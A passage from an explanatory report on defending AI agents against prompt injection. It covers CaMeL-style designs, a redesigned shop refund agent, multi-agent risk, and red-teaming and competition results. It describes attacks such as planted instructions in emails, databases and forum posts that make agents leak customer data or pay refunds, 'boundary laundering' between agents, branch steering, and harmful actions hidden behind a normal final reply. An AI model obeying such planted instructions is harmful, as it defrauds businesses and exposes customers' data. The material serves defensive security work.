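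Later tests found CaMeL similarly secure but much less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's released code, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The paper's own competing system completed 59 but did not stop every attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL to their test setup, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed, so the 30% figure applies to that configuration and does not establish a limit on the design.

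CaMeL's policy checks seem to account for much of both its protection and its loss of usefulness. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that with the checks off, 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded against an agent using the model MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. Without the checks, even the fixed program wasn't always secure. When asked to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the planning model wrote a loop that could carry out an instruction for any available tool, so the file's author could choose which tools to use.

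CaMeL also costs more to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, CaMeL needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent for the median task. If the refund agent's model cost 10 cents per case without CaMeL, adding it would raise the cost of 300 cases a day from $30 to about $83. The shop could justify the extra $53 a day if it prevented one $6,000 theft every few months.

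### CaMeL's successors

CaMeL protects one agent, but companies increasingly divide work among several. The shop might have one agent look up orders, another write to customers and a third coordinate them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a similar three-agent system and ran CaMeL separately inside each agent. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

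The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the text in a written request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as its user's instruction and planned an extra email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and untrusted values between agents separately, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

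They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo with 949 attacked cases per model. The percentages are attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
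| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9% average, but the table doesn't show whether organizations using recent models need CaMeL, because the attacks didn't adapt to each model's defenses. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed tests like these often overstate protection, although some designs that restrict an agent's actions held up against adaptive attacks. A structural guarantee is most valuable against attacks that tests don't yet include.

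Stronger models also lose less usefulness under CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, using CaMeL inside each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate for those two by less than one additional point. Peters-Gill and colleagues used no security policies in these tests, so the fixed programs alone caused the loss. Adding strict policies would probably lower completion rates further.

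FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), also tracks where data came from and hides untrusted data from the planner, but its planner chooses one action at a time instead of writing the whole program first. On AgentDojo, FIDES performed a wide range of tasks securely with what its developers call a modest loss of usefulness.

Data tracking can also reduce the number of approval requests, because the agent needs to ask only when an action fails a policy check. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a basic agent asked for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times as often as agents with these checks, and completed the same share of tasks. At those rates, the checks would cut 300 requests a day to between 115 and 200, which is helpful but probably still too many for a supervisor, given how quickly approval fatigue sets in.

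Agents that operate a computer through its screen are much harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a planning model wrote a complete program before the system processed any screen content. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and pages that weren't available to it in advance. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

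Policies are also hard to write for such agents. A rule can distinguish sending an email from reading one, but a click at a given point on the screen might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker disguises an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement without leaving its plan.

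Widely used products generally haven't adopted designs this strict. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, still relies on its model-based classifier. But the idea of checking each action separately from the agent's access has spread. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells companies that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there. Security teams should also verify whom the agent is acting for.

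### When the customer may be the attacker

For the refund agent, that last check is the hardest part. Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL assumes the user's request is trustworthy. That assumption suits an employee who asks an assistant to sort the office email, but the refund agent takes its requests from customers, any of whom might be an attacker. If the shop gave a customer's email to CaMeL's planning model as the user's request, an attacker could dictate the plan by asking for a program that refunds every order, though policies might still block the payments.

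Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a similar system, a furniture retailer's chatbot that can file returns and cancel orders. They apply only two of their six patterns to it, the action-selector and context minimization. They find that a filter for off-topic messages is easy to evade, because an attacker can put a furniture question and an unrelated request in the same message. They suggest protecting other customers' orders by making the customer sign in before a return, or by limiting each session to one customer's data.

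Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed much more often when the user gives a vague instruction that lets the text determine what the agent does. "Deal with this email" is one such instruction, and the refund agent's task is much the same. The shop therefore has to decide on the steps itself, before any customer writes in.

### The redesigned refund agent

In the new design, ordinary code takes every refund case through the same steps:

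1. Code matches the sender's address to a customer account and lists the items that customer has bought. Email from unknown addresses goes to staff.
2. A reading model without tools receives the email and the list of items. It fills in a form with the item, the problem (broken, wrong item, never arrived or other) and the request (refund, replacement or other).
3. Code rejects any form containing a value that isn't on the lists. It sends replacement requests and anything marked "other" to staff.
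4. The transaction controller takes the price from the order record and checks that nobody has already refunded the item. A supervisor must approve the refund if the total for the case exceeds $500.
5. The mail tool sends a standard message to the address on file, asking the customer to sign in to the shop's website and confirm the request.
6. Once the customer confirms, the controller pays the original payment method.

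Suppose an attacker who has bought three items sends an email that completely hijacks the reading model. The model can fill in the form in only 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 ways. It can't specify another customer's order, an amount or a recipient, because the form has no field for them. It also doesn't receive the address lines, where an attacker might have hidden a second instruction. A free-text field would weaken this protection because it could pass instructions to the next model that read it.

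The table compares this design with the earlier versions.

| | Original agent | With the permission table | With a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next step | The model | The model, within limits | The shop's code |
| Most a thief can take in one case | $6,000 | The price of the thief's own orders | The price of one item the thief bought |
| Refund from a forged email | Possible | Possible | Blocked unless someone signs in and confirms |
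| What a hijacked model can email | Anything, to anyone | Any plain text, to the address on file | Nothing beyond the standard message |
| Unusual requests | The agent tries to handle them | The agent tries to handle them | Staff handle them |

The permission table had already removed most of the financial risk and lowered the agent's risk level from high to medium. The fixed plan mainly prevents false promises in the shop's name and unrequested refunds. The drawback is that the model no longer chooses any actions, so this part of the system is hardly an agent anymore.

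The shop can still use a real agent for its employees, whose requests it has better reason to trust. Suppose a batch of lamps was faulty, and an employee asks the agent to prepare refunds for everyone who complained yesterday. A system like CaMeL might write this program:

```
for email in emails_received(yesterday):
    broken = reading_model("Does this report a broken lamp?",
                           email, answer="yes or no")
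    if broken == "yes":
        order = lamp_order_for(email.sender)
        propose_refund(order)
```

The planning model writes the program before any model reads the emails. An instruction planted in an email can change only that email's answer from no to yes. The policy for `propose_refund` then requires the order to belong to the sender, and the transaction controller runs its usual checks. These checks run outside the model, so instructions in an email can't override them.

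Tallam and Miller suggest adjusting CaMeL's policies to the grade of each action. The checks would range from a basic one for reading low-risk data to the full check plus strong approval for anything irreversible or externally visible. They expect this to let more legitimate work through, but they don't test it with CaMeL. The shop could use the idea for its employees' agent, where a few approvals a day are realistic.

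### Remaining risks

Neither version stops a customer who falsely claims that a lamp is broken, because the plan includes a branch for broken lamps. Such a lie is branch steering without any technical trick. The shop can make lying less profitable by asking for expensive items back before it pays.

The reading model can also make a mistake that every rule permits. Suppose a customer has bought a $60 lamp and a $140 lamp, and the $60 one arrives broken. If the model selects the $140 lamp, the controller will find a real order, a correct price and no earlier refund. The customer may not object to an extra $80 when asked to confirm. Van hamme and colleagues argue that teams should assess such accidents as rigorously as attacks when a system can act on its own.

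A policy can be wrong. If the employees' agent may email "any known customer", a planted instruction could send one customer's details to another. The rule should allow email only to the customer in the current case. Tags can be wrong too. A developer might mark everything in the order database as trusted because it belongs to the shop, forgetting that customers typed the address lines. CaMeL would then apply its policies as if those lines were trusted. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain the policies, and Tallam and Miller warn that companies with hundreds of tools can end up with duplicated and inconsistent ones, though the shop has few enough rules for one person to read them all.

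The most predictable drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. If a fifth of the shop's 300 daily cases don't fit the form, staff will have to handle 60. At five minutes each, that is five hours of work a day, and managers may respond by adding a free-text field or letting the model choose actions again. Before building anything, the shop can estimate how many cases won't fit by trying to fill in the form by hand from a few hundred old emails.

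## Changes and combinations that alter the risk level

Even if the shop scores its refund agent correctly, the medium rating describes the agent only as it was on the day of the assessment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives a "static snapshot" and advise a new assessment whenever an agent's capabilities, tools or deployment context change. The rating can also become wrong even if nobody changes the agent, for example because another agent starts sending it messages.

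### Changes to a single agent

Each change below could undermine a judgment behind the refund agent's approved design.

| Change | Judgment that may fail | Whether software can detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The existing controls cover everything the agent can do | Yes, by comparing the agent's tools with the approved list |
| Wider data access | A hijacked agent can reveal only the sender's own orders | Yes for a new permission, but not reliably for new kinds of data in a table the agent already reads |
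| Persistent memory | Planted text disappears when the case ends | Yes for a memory setting, less easily if the agent saves notes that it later rereads |
| Replaced model | Earlier test results still apply | Yes if the version number changes, but a provider could alter a model without renaming it |
| Fewer approvals | A person checks large refunds | Yes for a higher threshold, only indirectly if supervisors stop reading requests |
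| Changed third-party component | The component still does what reviewers examined | Yes for software the shop installs, usually not for a service on someone else's server |

Some of these changes raise a TrustX score. Long-term memory, for example, would raise the persistence score from 2 to 3 and make the agent high risk. Other changes can defeat a control without changing any score. Suppose the shop adds a tool for correcting customers' contact details. The agent's action authority score is already 2, for creating or modifying content, so its risk level stays at medium. But a planted instruction could now make the agent replace another customer's email address with the attacker's. The lookup restriction and the address allow-list both rely on the address on file, so they would then treat the attacker as that customer.

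Approval limits can change for many agents at once. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes an attacker who edits a shared configuration file and raises the refund approval threshold from $500 to $50,000. Every agent that uses the file then pays large refunds without approval. Because the agents all behave alike, monitoring may classify the change as a legitimate update. Software can catch the change by comparing the threshold with the approved value. Software can't directly detect that supervisors have stopped reading requests, but IMDA suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond.

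A change in the business can alter the agent's risk level even when nothing technical changes. If the shop starts selling medical supplies, its order records will reveal customers' health problems, although the agent reads the same table with the same permissions. IMDA therefore lists business changes, unusual behavior and new legal requirements as reasons for a review, alongside technical changes such as model updates.

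### The procurement agent

Several such judgments fail in the procurement agent example introduced earlier, from the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. An attacker compromises one of the agent's low-risk tools and inherits the agent's broad access to finances, email and contracts. The organization had examined those permissions only when it first deployed the agent, and other agents had since come to rely on its output and trust its actions.

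A design-stage review should have caught the excessive permissions. The growing trust is harder to catch because the procurement agent's own tools and permissions haven't changed. Suppose a payment agent at first pays an invoice only after finding a signed contract, but later pays whatever the procurement agent has approved. The procurement agent's blast radius now includes everything the payment agent can pay. A reviewer would have to look at the payment agent or the messages between the two agents to notice this.

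The compromised tool's low risk grade was also misleading. The tool may have been harmless alone, but it could influence an agent with access to money, so reviewers should have graded it by what an attacker could do through that agent.

An attacker uses carefully worded requests to make an agent do things that an ordinary user could not. Security specialists call such an agent a "confused deputy", a trusted program that misuses its authority on someone else's behalf. The logs record a trusted agent performing permitted actions, which delays detection.

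### Checking authorization at each tool call

The guidance also warns against checking permissions only at start-up. Suppose the refund agent's software loads its permissions at midnight and reuses them all day. At 9 a.m. the shop notices suspicious refunds and withdraws the agent's permission to propose refunds. The agent can still propose them for another 15 hours because its software is using the permissions it loaded at midnight. The support agent in the guidance had the same weakness because it relied on old permission checks.

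A check at each call could work as follows:

1. The agent's software sends a request that identifies the agent, the action, the target and the person the agent is acting for.
2. A central service, which the guidance calls a policy decision point, compares the request with the rules in force at that moment.
3. If the rules allow the action, the service issues a credential that works only for that action and soon expires.
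4. The tool carries out the action, and the system logs the decision.

The shop handles 300 cases a day with up to 12 calls each, so it would need at most 3,600 checks a day, which ordinary software can easily handle. The guidance recommends checking every request centrally and requiring credentials issued at the moment of use for high-impact or privileged actions.

These checks alone would not have stopped the procurement attack, because the agent's broad permissions were still valid and the fraudulent payments would have passed. The organization also needed narrower permissions and a rule that took into account who was behind each request. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. If the central service applied this rule to every request, a clerk who can't approve payments couldn't get the procurement agent to approve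 one.

### Two medium-risk agents that are dangerous together

The TrustX framework rates a group of agents at the risk level of its riskiest member. Liu and colleagues reason that a high-risk agent can easily pass its effects on to a low-risk one. That is a good reason not to rate the group any lower, but the group can be riskier than any of its members.

Suppose the shop has two other agents. A *web agent* reads saved copies of public forums and courier websites and writes a daily note about delivery delays. It has no private data. A *records agent* answers employees' questions about orders and can email any customer in the database. It reads only employees' questions and order records, excluding the free-text fields that customers fill in.

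The table shows plausible TrustX scores for the dimensions that matter most. The other dimensions score no higher than 2.

| Dimension | Web agent | Records agent | Both as one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Action authority | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| System reach | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data sensitivity | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress paths | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Connecting agents that are each medium risk can make the group higher risk. Suppose an employee lets a records agent read a web agent's daily note so that it can warn customers about delays. An attacker buys a cheap item to be listed in the customer database, then posts an instruction on a forum. The web agent copies the instruction into its note. The records agent treats the instruction as an employee's request and emails the attacker a list of other customers' orders.

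Neither agent could have caused this leak alone, because the web agent had no data to steal and the records agent read nothing an outsider had written. Together they have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. Scoring the pair as a single system doesn't help, since none of the twelve dimensions covers whether an agent reads text from outsiders. An assessor who had already thought of the attack might raise the blast radius score to 3, but an assessor wouldn't discover the attack by scoring the system. Liu and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of multi-agent systems to future work.

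A data flow diagram covering both agents would show the path. IMDA recommends "taint tracing", or mapping how untrusted data can move through a system. The shop could then make the connection safer by limiting the note to a courier's name from a fixed list and a number of days, so that it can't contain an instruction.

The number of possible connections grows faster than the number of agents. A group of *n* agents can have *n*(*n* − 1) one-way connections, so 2 agents can have 2 and 10 agents can have 90. The shop should therefore block messages between agents by default and approve each connection separately. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, has a similar policy for AI features in other companies' software. By default, these features can act only within their vendor's own products, because their behavior across platforms may not have been thoroughly tested.

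### Evidence that safe agents can form an unsafe group

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely together. It also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will run a dangerous program. The proof uses an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will run the dangerous program requires predicting whether the harmless one will finish, which no algorithm can do for every program.

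Real computers have limited memory and time, so the question is answerable in principle, though answering it can still take far too long. These worst-case results are about agents in general and don't prevent the shop from proving something narrower about its own system, such as that the mail tool can never send to an address outside the allow-list.

Experiments support using the highest risk level among a group's members as the group's minimum. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) found that a group's safety largely tracked that of its weakest model, and that one agent's false belief could spread through the text the agents shared. Across 18 models, those that better resisted forged documents tended to be worse at resisting another agent's unsupported claim, with a rank correlation of −0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. A shop that tested its records agent only with forged documents could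 therefore misjudge how that agent would treat the web agent's note.

The paper recommends that each agent pass on the original evidence with its conclusion, so the next agent can check the conclusion. This helps against false claims, but here it would also bring the attacker's forum post to the records agent. The shop would do better to use ordinary code to check reported delays against the courier's tracking data.

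Groups of agents can also fail without an attacker. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares a model that receives a harmful request directly with one that can delegate the task to a subordinate, and describes harm that arises purely from delegation, even when each agent is aligned on its own. IMDA gives a more ordinary example. A customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Both follow their instructions, but a customer could be promised a refund that never arrives. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that such failures often take time to develop, so approving each agent separately can miss them.

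### How much existing frameworks cover

A shop might hope that an established framework already lists these dangers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by comparing 16 security and governance frameworks in March 2026. They used generative AI to draft about 1,700 threats to multi-agent systems, had a specialist review them, and organized the results into 193 items in nine categories. They then scored every framework on every item:

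- 1 for minimal guidance;
- 2 for moderate or indirect coverage;
- 3 for a direct and specific countermeasure.

An item counted as covered if it scored at least 2. The table shows the four frameworks with the highest coverage and the one with the lowest.

| Framework | Items covered | Items with a score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Agentic Security Initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
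| ATFAA-SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines | 6.2% | 0% |

Even the OWASP initiative has direct countermeasures for only 28 of the 193 items, with indirect coverage for 98 and minimal guidance for the other 67. Non-determinism, where a model acts differently on the same input, was the weakest category, with an average score of 1.23 across all frameworks. Data leakage followed at 1.34, and the exploitation of trust, including trust between agents, at 1.37. The leak through the web agent and the records agent involves both data leakage and the exploitation of trust.

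The percentages depend heavily on the list of threats, and each item counts equally regardless of how likely or harmful it is. Five items scored 1 in every framework, but three of them concern two specialized planning methods and another is a catch-all for "other" trust risks. The claim in the paper's abstract that no framework covers a majority of any category can't be right, because a framework that covers 65.3% of all items must cover more than half of at least one category. The scores still show roughly where written guidance is thin.

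An earlier paper, *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), found more specific gaps in OWASP's guide. The guide treated invented facts as isolated events, although one agent's invented facts can become another agent's input. It also left out the confusion that can arise when an agent reads text from several agents with different roles.

### When to reclassify

IMDA suggests matching the review to the size of the change. A small edit to a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment. Recognizing which changes matter is difficult, since the connection between the web agent and the records agent looked like a minor convenience.

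A practical rule is to reclassify an agent before any change that

- gives it a new action, new data or longer memory;
- replaces its model or an outside component;
- removes or weakens a control that its risk level depends on;
- lets text from a new source reach it, including text from another agent;
- lets another system act on its output without checking it.

The shop can automate part of this. It should keep a record of each agent's approved tools, permissions, model version, memory settings, approval limits and connections. Software can compare the running agent with that record at start-up and after every configuration change, and stop the agent if the two differ. For changes that software can't detect, such as a new product line or careless approvals, someone should review the record on a fixed schedule, perhaps every three months, and after any incident.

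## What security testing of a finished agent can show

The shop can compare the running refund agent with its approved record to confirm that it has the right tools and limits. But the shop has to run the agent and attack it to find out whether the limits work and what the model does when it reads a hostile email.

### Five kinds of test

Red teaming is testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Security teams combine it with other tests that measure different things:

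| Kind of test | What happens | What it measures | Use for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark run | Testers run a fixed set of tasks and attacks | Resistance to known attacks | Compare two models before choosing one |
| Automated attack | A program writes attacks, sees the results and tries again | Resistance to an attacker who adapts and never tires | Reword a hostile email until the reading model fills in the form wrongly |
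| Human red teaming | People invent attacks | Resistance to attackers with imagination | Pay testers to obtain refunds they aren't owed |
| Penetration test | Specialists attack the software around the model | Flaws in code, settings and credentials | Attack the transaction controller, mail tool and stored passwords |
| Monitoring after release | Software and staff watch real cases | How often recognizable trouble occurs in real use | Flag repeated refunds to one account |

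Benchmarks, automated attacks and human red teaming usually produce an attack success rate. A penetration test produces a list of flaws. Monitoring produces a count of incidents, which leaves out any it fails to detect.

The results of penetration tests go out of date as attackers' tools improve. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. The tested models lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so ordinary OpenAI customers could not simply repeat the attack. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organizations to treat any cyber-risk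 analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

Red teaming still needs common standards, because without them two reports of a "1% attack success rate" can describe very different tests. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for rigorous red teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a company that sells red teaming.

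### New attacks against an old benchmark

In January 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much the choice of attacks matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces also used to test CaMeL. AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time.

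CAISI's staff and red teamers from the UK institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on tasks they had set aside, so that an attack couldn't score well just by fitting the tasks used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the simulated bank, travel agency and Slack workspace, which suggests that a real attacker wouldn't need to know an agent's environment in detail.

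Both measurements used the same model. The 11% figure measured its resistance to attacks that already existed when CAISI began testing, and a shop that relied on that figure would have badly underestimated its risk.

CAISI also warns against relying on the average success rate across attack goals. Its testers tried to make the agent do five things, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between goals, and the potential harm varied even more. The shop should likewise report results separately for injections that turn a refund request into a replacement request and injections that reveal a customer's address.

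### Defenses that failed once attackers adapted

The same problem affects products and techniques that are said to stop prompt injection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defenses, most of which were reported to stop nearly all attacks. Some of the defenses were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden answers from a model.

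Their attacks were *adaptive*, meaning the attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. The attacker repeatedly proposes some text, tries it, scores the result, and uses the score to propose better text. In some experiments a language model proposed the changes, and in others the model was also trained on the scores. More than 500 people took part in a separate online competition. The table gives results for some of the defenses against prompt injection.

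| Approach | Defense | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model which text or task to follow | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Train the model on example attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Scan text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| Scan text with a separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Run the model twice and compare its tool calls | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

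Spotlighting uses delimiters to separate text the model should trust from text it shouldn't. On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, success rates had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The GovTech framework makes a measure similar to Spotlighting mandatory, and these results are a good reason not to rely heavily on it.

The search program broke 69% of a selected set of defenses and scenarios, while the human participants collectively broke all of them. A defense can therefore survive an automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find. Because the result compares hundreds of people with one program, it doesn't show that a single tester would beat the program.

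Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defense could be broken, and they did not study the cost of an attack. Cost matters to the shop because a thief who can gain only the price of a lamp won't spend thousands of dollars on the attack. All 12 defenses they tested also depend on a model's behavior, unlike CaMeL, whose policies still hold after an attacker has fooled the model that reads the untrusted text.

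### Two public competitions

Competitions let many people attack many models under the same rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. Almost 2,000 participants attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts made an agent violate its policy. Every model failed at least once on every type of violation that participants tried to cause.

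Dividing the successes by the attempts gives a rate of about 3.4%, but the paper reports an average of 12.7%, calculated over user sessions. A session could presumably include several attempts. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader needs to know which one a report uses.

Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 36.8% and 4.2%. These results are a concern for an agent whose main job is to read email, because attackers can hide instructions in the messages.

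The organizers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt was enough to cause between 20% and 60% of the violations, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

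These rates are lower than in the first competition, but the models, scenarios and rules had all changed, so the drop doesn't measure progress. An agent can also do harm and then send a normal reply, and this finding is more useful to the shop. Staff who read a sample of outgoing emails would miss such an attack, so they need to check the agent's refunds and lookups.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while real attackers usually know less. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because a few skilled participants strongly influenced the results and a more skilled group might have done better.

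CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks often carried over from more resistant models to weaker ones, but usually not the other way around. The shop should therefore test its agent with attacks that have beaten strong models. It should also repeat the tests if it switches to a cheaper model, because attacks that failed before may now succeed.

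### Results for 2026 models

Models have become much more resistant since those competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, includes results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The benchmark covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks, which were chosen because they worked on many models. The table shows the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

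| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The choice of model greatly affects how well an agent resists attack. The most resistant model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% at 15 attempts, while most others were between 24% and 53%.

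Attack success rates also vary by type of agent. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of tests in which it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% of coding tests and none of the tests in which it called tools, as the refund agent does.

Anthropic published these results about its own products, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan switched off Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection and may have tested competitors with theirs on, so in this respect the comparison did not favor Claude. In about 23% of runs, a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The results therefore describe the product customers use better than they describe the new model alone.

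A bigger limitation is that the attacks were fixed. Attackers developed them against other models, and Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions. CAISI's experience suggests that attackers who concentrated on Fable 5.1 would succeed more than 1% of the time.

In OpenAI's tests, as in the first competition, hidden attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red. Attacks hidden in material that agents processed succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and 2.94% against Luna, another version of GPT-5.6. OpenAI used its own tests, so these numbers can't be compared with Gray Swan's.

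Results can also change when a benchmark does. The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts on an earlier version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The September figure is 4.8%, but the September results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test conditions had changed. Someone who compared only the two figures might conclude that the model had become less safe.

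Both companies have since released newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. An organization that adopts either should look for security test results that cover that exact model and the kind of agent it is building.

### What happens over many attempts

An attacker can send the shop more than one email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the accumulation formula puts the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts often violate the formula's assumptions, so the table compares its predictions with what testers measured.

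| Model and test | 1 attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five goals | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat.

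The formula overestimates the risk in every row, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent performs 100 different tasks and attacks succeed 1% of the time on average. If the rate is 1% for every task, an attacker who tries one task 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If attacks always succeed on one task and never on the other 99, the average is the same, but an attacker who tries a randomly chosen task 100 times has only a 1% chance of success. An attacker who finds the weak task will succeed every time.

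The way testers calculate a success rate can hide this difference. Anthropic reported that its automated attacker succeeded against a browser agent using Opus 4.5 on 1.4% of attacks with improved safeguards, down from 8.0% with none. Anthropic gave the attacker 100 attempts in each test environment and calculated the rate over all attacks. A rate of 1.4% could mean that the attacker succeeded once or twice in almost every environment, or repeatedly in a few. The improvement is real in either case, but to judge what a persistent attacker could do, the shop would need the share of environments where at least one attack succeeded.

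Testers should therefore report attack success separately for each task and after different numbers of attempts. The shop can do this easily because outsiders can reach only one of its agent's tasks. It should base the largest number of attempts on how many emails an attacker could send before the daily limit or a suspicious employee stopped them.

### What zero successes show

Suppose the shop's testers send *n* hostile emails and every attack fails. The true success rate, *p*, may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

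(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true rate were higher than the bound, testing would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. The last column below shows what an attacker could achieve if the true rate equaled the bound.

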